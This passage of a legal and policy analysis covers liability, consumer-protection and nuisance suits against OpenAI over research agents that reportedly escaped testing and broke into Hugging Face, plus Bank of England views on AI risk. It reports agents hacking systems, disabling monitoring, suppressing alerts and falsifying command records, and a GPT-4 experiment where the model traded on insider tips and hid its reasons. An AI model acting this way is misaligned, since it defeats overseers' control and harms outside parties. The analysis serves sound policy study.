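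In early 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI. He paused them until a trial judge was assigned, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's order (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. In April, a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit over Soelberg's own death, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

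Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Raines, announced three more lawsuits by families in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five new private complaints that week, alongside eight suits by state attorneys general.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Conway had to reason by analogy, but the EU's Directive 2024/2853, *Liability for defective products* (2024), explicitly treats software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. According to the European Parliament's official summary, also titled *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, but a major update, or an AI system's continued learning, can change an older product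 so much that it counts as a new one.

A question similar to the speech question could still arise, because the Directive does not treat information as a product. A developer might argue that a chatbot's harmful sentence is information, like a sentence in an e-book. But the Directive's introduction states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. That fits misalignment unusually well, since a developer could not escape liability merely by showing that it had intended different behaviour.

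#### Who can claim, and for what

The Directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons, not companies. Their heirs, or an insurer that has already paid them, can take over the claim. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even if the owner also uses them privately. Financial loss on its own, privacy violations and discrimination are not grounds for a claim.

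#### Help with evidence

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But the developer usually holds most of the evidence, so a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose it. If the developer does not disclose it, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, so a breach of the AI Act could make a private claim easier to prove.

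If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the AI system is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. A bereaved parent would not have to explain how a neural network produced a particular reply. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

#### The remaining defences

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. It can also argue that the defect arose after the product's release, but not when the defect comes from software or updates under its control. This second defence will rarely help a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers.

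Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect even with the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time. Whether it succeeds could depend on how broadly a court describes the defect. Researchers have warned for years that AI agents may cheat or ignore limits, but perhaps nobody could have predicted exactly how a particular agent would do so. Member states can remove this defence for particular types of product.

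Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher quoted by Soares, points to a defence for products that left the manufacturer's control against its will. He asks whether a developer could just say that it didn't want an escape to happen, or whether it would have to show what it did to prevent one. As the Directive's introduction describes it, the defence applies only when another person caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. That would cover a model stolen by a thief, but not one that copied itself to an outside server. The developer of an escaped model would probably do better to argue that it never put the model on the market.

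### Could Hugging Face claim?

The July 2026 break-in happened before the new Directive could apply. If the same attack happened in 2027 with newly released models, the Directive would apply as follows.

| Question | Answer under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Whose interest? | Individuals harmed by a defective product |
| What triggers the law? | Death, injury, or damage to private property or data |
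| Who bears the duty? | The manufacturer, including the developer of a model built into another company's product |
| Before or after harm? | After |
| What must the claimant show? | A defect, damage and a causal link, with the help of presumptions |
| What can a court order? | Compensation |

Hugging Face is a company, so it would have no right to compensation, however strong its evidence.

Hugging Face's losses would also fall outside the Directive, which covers the destruction or corruption of data but not a leak. The agents read and copied data. Even if they had erased the company's datasets, the Directive would not cover the loss, because those were business data. It also would not cover the machines the company had to rebuild, because the company used them only for work. An individual who kept a hobby dataset on the site could claim if an agent destroyed the only copy, but not if the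 agent read it.

OpenAI could also argue that it had neither placed the unreleased research model on the EU market nor put it into service. This defence could fail because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use. As under the AI Act, everyday use by staff in the EU might count as putting the model into service, but a hacking test on computers outside the EU probably would not. The defence would not cover a model that customers could already use, but a claimant would have to link the damage to that model.

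Hugging Face could still sue for negligence under national law, which the Directive leaves in place. The EU once planned to make such claims easier.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission intended these rules to help businesses as well as individuals. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

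The break-ins of 2026 have revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit. Uuk said that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, think the law does not fully protect people or European businesses when AI companies run experiments that cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, says the AI Act is enough.

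Virkkunen's answer does not cover compensation, since a fine on OpenAI would not pay for rebuilding Hugging Face's machines. Reviving the 2022 text might not solve the problem either, because its disclosure rule applied only to high-risk systems, and a research model taking a hacking test may not count as high-risk.

### Does liability make developers more careful?

A developer usually knows more than any regulator about its models and what it would cost to make them safer. If it has to pay for the harm they cause, it has a reason to look for the most effective precautions itself. There is some evidence that companies respond to such lawsuits. Bloomberg Government reported that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. However, public attention to Adam's death may have mattered as much as the prospect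 of paying damages.

This incentive weakens when the harm is larger than the company can pay for, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion. But the developer can lose at most its $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. If it considers only money, it will refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would eliminate the risk.

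The Directive does little about this. It forbids member states to cap a manufacturer's liability, which the 1985 law allowed, but that does not help victims if the company cannot pay. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money. The Directive excludes nuclear accidents already covered by international conventions, which generally require plant operators to hold insurance or other financial security in advance.

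The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had money. The Hugging Face break-in might be such a case. But to set the amount, a court would need a reliable probability for the larger disaster, which risk regulators also lack.

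Liability also fails when victims cannot find out who harmed them. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and heavier liability would give the next company a reason to stay silent. If such an attack exposes passwords and criminals use them a year later, the victims may never learn that an AI agent was involved. The Directive's three-year time limit starts only when victims know, or should know, whom they can sue, but their rights normally expire ten years after the product entered the market.

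The evidence rules don't solve this problem, because they apply only once the victim has identified a defendant. A court must presume that a product was defective if its developer failed to build in activity logs that the law requires. This gives developers a reason to keep good records, but the records don't help a victim who does not know which developer to sue.

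## Consumer protection: Florida and California against OpenAI

Under consumer protection law, a state attorney general can sue a business that misled the public or treated it unfairly, even without an injured client. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the practice and impose penalties. Florida and California have both used this power against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 over harm to people who use ChatGPT. California sued in November over agents that had escaped from tests, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face, although no consumer had asked those agents to do anything.

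### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer agency, enforces a statute that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Every state has a similar law.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The test doesn't require intent to deceive or a loss. If a company advertises that it encrypts its customers' messages but stores them as plain text, it has deceived those customers even if no outsider ever reads a message.

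A business practice can be unfair even if the company says nothing false. Congress defined unfairness in 1994 as conduct that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company that keeps charging people after they cancel a subscription clearly meets this test. A motorcycle maker usually doesn't, because riders know the danger and accept it in exchange for something they want.

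Florida's consumer protection law requires courts to give great weight to federal interpretations. California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. California courts have never settled on one test for "unfair". Some use the federal test, while others weigh the harm against the company's reasons.

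### Florida: a chatbot and its users

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. It contains ten counts, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The counts fall under the state's consumer statute, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an order to stop the practices, and the surrender of profits.

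In its deception claim, Florida compares OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's performance. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and OpenAI assured parents in its posts that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. Florida alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It then lists ChatGPT's failures, such as inventing court cases, which led to fines for lawyers who relied on them. In one study, two people described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a chatbot, which told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

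Florida cites a study that found errors in 45% of chatbot answers about world events, but the study covered several companies' products, which makes it weaker evidence against OpenAI. ChatGPT's interface has also long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. This helps OpenAI, though a small notice may not correct the impression that a large advertising campaign creates.

Florida's unfairness claim asserts that the injuries are substantial, outweigh any benefit of using ChatGPT and cannot reasonably be avoided. It will be hard to prove that the injuries outweigh the benefits of a product with millions of users in Florida alone. The claim is stronger for children, who are less able to judge the danger. Florida alleges that the free version had no age check, and that the parental controls OpenAI added in September 2025 work only if a family links its accounts. OpenAI disputes this, saying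 in a June statement reported by Fortune (2026) that it had built age prediction and released tools for parents.

Florida also alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The people killed were not using ChatGPT, so the negligence and nuisance counts fit their deaths better than a statute about injury to consumers. The state opened a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the shooting. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying "we work continuously to strengthen our safeguards" against harmful intent and misuse, according to the radio station KIOA.

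### Eight more states add the rogue agents

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate consumer protection suits against OpenAI. Most of their allegations resemble Florida's, but Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accused the company of creating rogue models that hacked other companies and lied to users. The states connect these accusations to the others through safety testing, alleging that OpenAI led people to believe it tested ChatGPT adequately while it undermined safety in pursuit of profit.

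The states are using a method that worked against Meta. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. A judge later added $567 million in relief. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), republished from the newsletter Platformer, predicts that OpenAI will reuse some of Meta's defences, including free speech and the argument that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app.

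The remedies go well beyond advertising. The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are "aligned with human values". A judge would normally expect an order to correct the violation, and it is hard to see how misleading claims about a chatbot could justify stopping a whole line of research. Courts also have no agreed test of alignment to apply. The request shows that some attorneys general see consumer law as a way to regulate how companies develop AI, even before a product exists.

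OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was reviewing what it calls misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

### California: safety promises as the deceptive act

California's suit concerns the agents themselves. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, names the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls. The complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance.

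Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI made misleading statements when it repeatedly told its customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. He alleges that the company had removed safeguards, broken its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents were getting out.

California's approach makes loss of control a consumer matter even if no consumer encountered one of the agents. The break-in is mainly evidence that a public claim by OpenAI was false. California does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers, although a prosecutor would have to prove intent under the federal hacking law. It also does not matter that OpenAI never released the research model, because the company made its promises in public.

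California courts have accepted a similar argument before. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued Nike over press releases and letters defending conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. The state's Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, which the law may punish if it is misleading, even though customers never saw the factories and the conditions did not change the shoes. The parties settled before a trial determined whether Nike's statements were false.

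OpenAI can still argue that its statements about testing did not matter to buyers. Someone who pays for help with homework may not care how the company isolates a hacking test, but a business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its computers probably does, so California's case is stronger for such customers. A court may also dismiss a general statement that safety is "core to our mission" as a slogan, but it can check a claim that OpenAI tested a particular model in isolation and under constant monitoring.

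OpenAI accepts much of the basic story in its August report, but Bonta's claims that it misled the public and put growth ahead of safety are allegations. The complaint also conflicts with the report on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but according to the report, OpenAI's staff found the evidence after an internal alert.

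The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number means little without a definition of "lost control", since an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that takes over a server might each count once.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company pointed to its technical report, a separate independent report and stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Google have had similar incidents, but a company cannot defend a misleading statement by showing that its competitors have the same problem. OpenAI's argument may matter more when a judge decides what to order, since stricter rules for one developer would leave the others free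 to run the same tests.

### A developer that promises nothing

California's deception theory applies to a company that published a detailed account of its isolation and monitoring, but hardly to one that never said anything about safety, even if both ran the same hacking test with the same result. Lawyers could therefore reasonably advise AI companies to publish less.

An omission can also be deceptive if it leaves customers with a false impression. This might apply to a company that sells agents and hides what it knows about them, but not to a laboratory with no customers to mislead. Unfairness is the better theory against a silent developer because it doesn't require a promise. However, the federal test requires injury to consumers, and Hugging Face bore its costs as a business that had bought nothing from the agents' developer. The California, New York and Illinois statutes on frontier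 models partly address developers' silence by requiring the largest ones to publish safety commitments.

On November 12, four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed suit in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, using a theory that does not depend on promises. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues mainly from the developers' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic's share prospectus, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

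The nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The nonprofits must still identify a law that the companies' work breaks, because a company's warning that its work is dangerous does not make it illegal. Unlike Bonta, they must also show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice, as private plaintiffs have had to do since 2004. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to respond to the practice.

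California's complaint treats nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company understood the danger. According to Boone, Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Courts need such evidence to decide what a company knew, but using it against developers gives them another reason to publish less.

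### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, which a state can ask a court to end. Traditional cases involved blocked roads, polluted rivers and explosives stored near homes. In the explosives cases, a court could act before an explosion. For California, a public nuisance claim, unlike a deception claim, requires no promise, customer or release, and its remedy, called abatement, addresses the danger itself.

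Since the 1990s, states and cities have tried to extend the old law of nuisance to whole industries, with mixed results. States included nuisance among their claims against tobacco companies, but most of that litigation ended in a 1998 settlement worth about $206 billion over 25 years, so it produced few rulings on nuisance. Courts rejected many suits against gun makers, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry broad protection from lawsuits.

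State courts have disagreed about whether manufacturers are liable for the harm caused by lead paint. In 2008, Rhode Island's Supreme Court overturned a verdict against paint manufacturers, partly because they no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability because the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the danger. The companies eventually settled for $305 million.

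Opioid cases were similarly divided. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance to the marketing of lawful products. Many other opioid claims ended in large settlements. A federal appeals court had described the worry behind such refusals in a 1993 asbestos case, warning that nuisance could become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort".

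California's claim against OpenAI avoids the main weakness of these cases. The paint makers had sold their product decades earlier, but OpenAI chose the test, removed the safeguards and ran the agents on its own computers, which is closer to storing explosives than to selling paint. Florida's nuisance claim concerns a product that millions of people use in their own homes, so it looks more like the industry cases that courts have disagreed about.

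OpenAI's best answer is that California has not shown interference with a public right, because the agents entered particular private systems and each owner can sue for its own losses. Bonta, the California Attorney General, argues that the danger extends to everyone who depends on a connected computer. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The court will also have to decide whether the danger continues, since OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards.

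| Question | Consumer protection law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interest? | Consumers and the public as an audience for OpenAI's claims | The public |
| What triggers the law? | A misleading statement or an unfair practice | A substantial and unreasonable danger or interference |
| Who bears the duty? | OpenAI, as a business | OpenAI, as the company that created the danger |
| Before or after harm? | Both | Both |
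| What must California show? | That OpenAI's safety claims were likely to deceive, or that its testing was unfair or unlawful | That the testing endangers a considerable number of people without adequate justification |
| What can a court order? | Changes to the practice, repayment, civil penalties | An end to the danger, sometimes with payment for the clean-up |

An abatement order could require outside checks of how OpenAI isolates its hacking tests before it runs another one. This would address the July failure more directly than correcting its advertising. But a judge with no background in AI would have to write the order and decide whether OpenAI had complied, and nuisance law gives very little guidance on how secure a test must be.

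### What counts as one violation?

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation.

If each loss of control is one violation, penalties for 80 incidents total 80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If each person who saw a misleading safety claim is one violation, penalties for a million people total 1,000,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 billion. The million is only an illustration, since nobody has established how many people read the statements or whether anyone was misled.

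California courts count violations by whatever unit seems reasonable in the circumstances. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a trial judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications by Johnson & Johnson and imposed $1,250 for each, or $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court reduced this to $302 million because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff told doctors. New Mexico's $375 million penalty against Meta must have involved at least 75,000 violations, since that state's statute allows at most $5,000 for each.

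Deception is the stronger basis for a large penalty because a company can make the same misleading statement to millions of people. But the amount depends more on the size of the audience than on the danger of the agents, so a popular chatbot company could owe billions over a test that hurt nobody, while an obscure laboratory that caused serious damage might owe a few thousand dollars. Judges can correct for this to some extent, because the statute requires them to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford.

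### The dispute over evidence

On August 4, soon after the break-in, a group of 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve everything related to it (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The group's letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its isolated environment was in fact isolated. The group also demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Alabama later issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

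California says its own subpoenas produced very little. It alleges that OpenAI supplied some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Both statements could be partly true, since a company can attend many meetings and still withhold the most important documents.

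The lawsuit gives California stronger tools for getting information from OpenAI, because each side can now demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. This could help even if California loses, because METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as weaknesses that other attackers could use, but a court can let the state's lawyers see them without making them public.

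### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta already had unusual influence over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit and state attorneys general oversee charities. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, his office secured concessions after investigating for a year and a half. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists among them commitments to prioritise safety and to use charitable assets for their intended purpose. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that includes an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

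If OpenAI broke a specific commitment in the agreement, Bonta might be able to enforce that commitment directly without proving that anyone was misled. The commitment could also be evidence of what OpenAI had promised. But the new complaint's heading cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, so California has not made breach of the agreement its main legal claim.

Delaware's attorney general, who negotiated alongside Bonta, said in 2025 that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The power to halt a release would have been of limited use in July because OpenAI never planned to release the research model.

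### Federal efforts to override state AI law

The FTC could bring a similar case, but its recent record on AI is mixed. In September 2025 it demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies about how their chatbots affect children, and it has continued to pursue businesses that exaggerate what their AI can do. Yet in December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing service whose software could generate fake customer reviews. The FTC concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. In its AI plan, the Trump administration had told the FTC to look for orders that did so.

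The Rytr decision suggests that the current FTC would want evidence of actual or likely injury before calling an AI product unfair. It would be less likely to object to California's deception claim for lack of such evidence, because that claim concerns what OpenAI said. But the FTC generally cannot obtain civil penalties for a first deceptive practice, while California and Florida can. If the states could no longer bring these claims, most of the threat of a large fine would disappear.

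In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Bonta wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it, according to his office, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to drop it. President Trump then tried to achieve some of the same result by executive order. On December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States whose laws it identified could lose some federal broadband money.

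The order also asked the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state law. The theory is that a state law requiring an AI model to change truthful answers would force the developer to deceive its users. Even if courts accept that theory, it would not affect California's suit, which seeks more truthful statements from OpenAI about its testing.

An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but it still has to persuade judges that a particular state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In March the White House asked Congress for a statute that would stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws.

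California's lawsuit falls on both sides of that line because the Unfair Competition Law applies to businesses generally, but Bonta wants to use it to change how OpenAI develops its models. A future federal statute might therefore preserve his claim about misleading statements but prevent a court from setting rules for OpenAI's tests. It could also block the eight states' request for limits on self-improving models.

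The political division is not clear-cut. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general, as does Florida. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta, a Democrat, is adding AI specialists to his office and has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority, given that Congress has long failed to agree on data protection. A single national standard would spare developers dozens of inconsistent court orders. But if Congress removed the states' powers before giving a federal agency comparable ones, fewer authorities could act on the next break-in.

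## Financial stability: how central banks and supervisors see AI

A state attorney general usually sues after a company has misled someone or put people in danger. Bank supervisors can act before then. They can question a bank about its AI at any time, order it to change its systems, and test how it would cope with a disaster. But their authority covers only the financial system, and most AI developers are outside it.

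The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, has repeatedly set out its view of AI since 2025. Its Financial Policy Committee looks for systemic risk, which in finance means risk to the financial system as a whole. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise individual firms. The Committee exists because a market can fail even when every firm in it is well run. For example, if a hundred funds each sensibly sell a falling bond, their combined sales can make its price collapse.

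### How the Bank's view changed

Misalignment was an early concern at the Bank. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Committee, asked whether AI could harm financial stability. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2024), the speech mentioned the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. Hall worried that a trading model whose only goal was profit might collude with others or destabilise a market.

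The Committee developed this idea in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). It warned that models might in future learn that market stress raises their profits, and then act to make stress more likely. They might also collude without their human managers intending or noticing it. Hall told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

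Parliament's Treasury Committee thought the Bank of England was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that criticism in an April 2026 letter, pointing to the Bank's simulations and scenario analysis (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Her tone had changed by June, when she said in a speech in Sintra, Portugal, that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, she compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching.

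In the Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Committee wrote that recent incidents had "further illustrated the challenges in aligning and controlling" AI agents, both individually and in groups. Nineteen months earlier, loss of control had been a hypothetical about trading models. The Committee now cited it as one reason for calling cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat.

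The Financial Stability Board is an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators. Its 2024 report, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, covered dependence on suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks and weak models, and briefly mentioned misaligned systems. Its 2025 report was mostly about measurement, because many authorities had only begun to monitor AI and lacked consistent data. The Board has since listed 12 practices for responsible adoption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These cover matters such as management oversight, testing and incidents at firms that adopt AI, but not the training of the underlying models.

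Four risks recur in these publications: many firms relying on similar models, dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and the debt and share prices of AI companies. Only some of these risks are closely related to misalignment.

### Many firms, similar models

Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey gave an early account of the first risk in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). They argued that firms would train their models on the same few large datasets, hire similarly trained people who favoured similar designs, and buy from the same suppliers. They added that rules written for simpler models would probably not address the combined effect. The Bank later applied the same reasoning to loans. If many lenders build on one free software component with a hidden bias, they could all misprice the same risk, much as banks did with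 mortgage debt before 2008.

A short calculation shows how much similarity can matter. Suppose that N firms each have a trading position that varies from day to day with variance σ², and that any two positions have correlation r. The variance of the average position is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)r]

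If 100 firms hold unrelated positions, r is 0 and the variance is 0.01σ², because most of the buying and selling cancels out. If r is 0.5, the variance is (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5)σ² = 0.505σ², about fifty times more. The typical swing, the square root of the variance, is about seven times larger. Adding firms hardly helps because the variance can never fall below rσ², so with r at 0.5, a market of 10,000 firms is almost as volatile as a market of 100.

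Each firm's variance is σ² in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the firms one at a time would see no difference. This is a good argument for a body like the Committee. The formula is simplified, though, because it treats all firms as equal in size and leaves out how prices respond. Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for AI traders, either.

A comparison in the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* suggests that the speed of selling can matter more than the volume. In autumn 2022, pension funds and insurers with similar hedging strategies sold so many British government bonds within a week that the market stopped working properly and the Bank had to intervene. In spring 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as much, but over a month, and the market kept working. The comparison is not about AI, but AI agents could do a month's selling in much less time.

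AI agents can herd without being misaligned, since each could be doing exactly what its owner wants. The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) describes the danger as agents acting identically, and the Committee has the same concern about deposits. If customers' agents all moved savings to the safest bank on the same morning, the other banks would have little time to raise cash.

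That is still some way off. Business Quarter reports the results of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still made, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Trading firms mostly used the more autonomous systems for research, coding and surveillance. But these are shares of firms, not of money, and a single large fund in the 2% could matter more than dozens of small lenders.

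### What trading agents do in experiments

Evidence on herding is more mixed than the speeches imply. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve gave language models a classic laboratory test. Each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader who ignores the clue and copies the others is herding. The models made the rational choice well over half the time, and nearly always in some versions, while human subjects did so about half the time. But the models herded when the researchers told them to maximise profit in a setting where copying others was profitable.

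This is reassuring about one cause of bubbles, but it does not remove the problem in the formula. A hundred copies of one model can take the same position without imitating anyone, because they read the same news and reason about it the same way. A test that gives each trader a different clue cannot detect that. The Bank's Project Logos, run with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, may be more informative because it lets central banks observe a group of language-model agents working as portfolio managers in a simulated market.

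Collusion has stronger experimental support. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated a market in which as few as two informed traders were programs that learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors should, which kept their joint profits high and made prices less accurate. When prices contained little random noise, each program learned that aggressive trading would provoke the others. When there was a lot of noise, all of them became too cautious after unlucky losses and did not learn that bolder trading would have been more profitable.

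The second mechanism would be very difficult to prosecute, because competition law generally requires an agreement or contact between rivals, and here there is neither. The simulated programs were much simpler than a modern language model, and a real market has many more participants, so the study shows that collusion can arise this way but not how common it would be. In November 2026, Hall still warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

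Experiments on concealment go back to 2023, when researchers at Apollo Research put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. A manager pressed it for better results, and a colleague passed on a tip about a secret merger. The scenario made clear that management would not approve of insider trading. The model traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs, and in about nine in ten of those it hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is long obsolete and the researchers built the scenario to create pressure, so these rates are a poor guide to the systems banks use now. Concealment still matters for financial supervision, which depends heavily on records and honest reports, and some of the agents in the July 2026 break-in also falsified records of their own commands.

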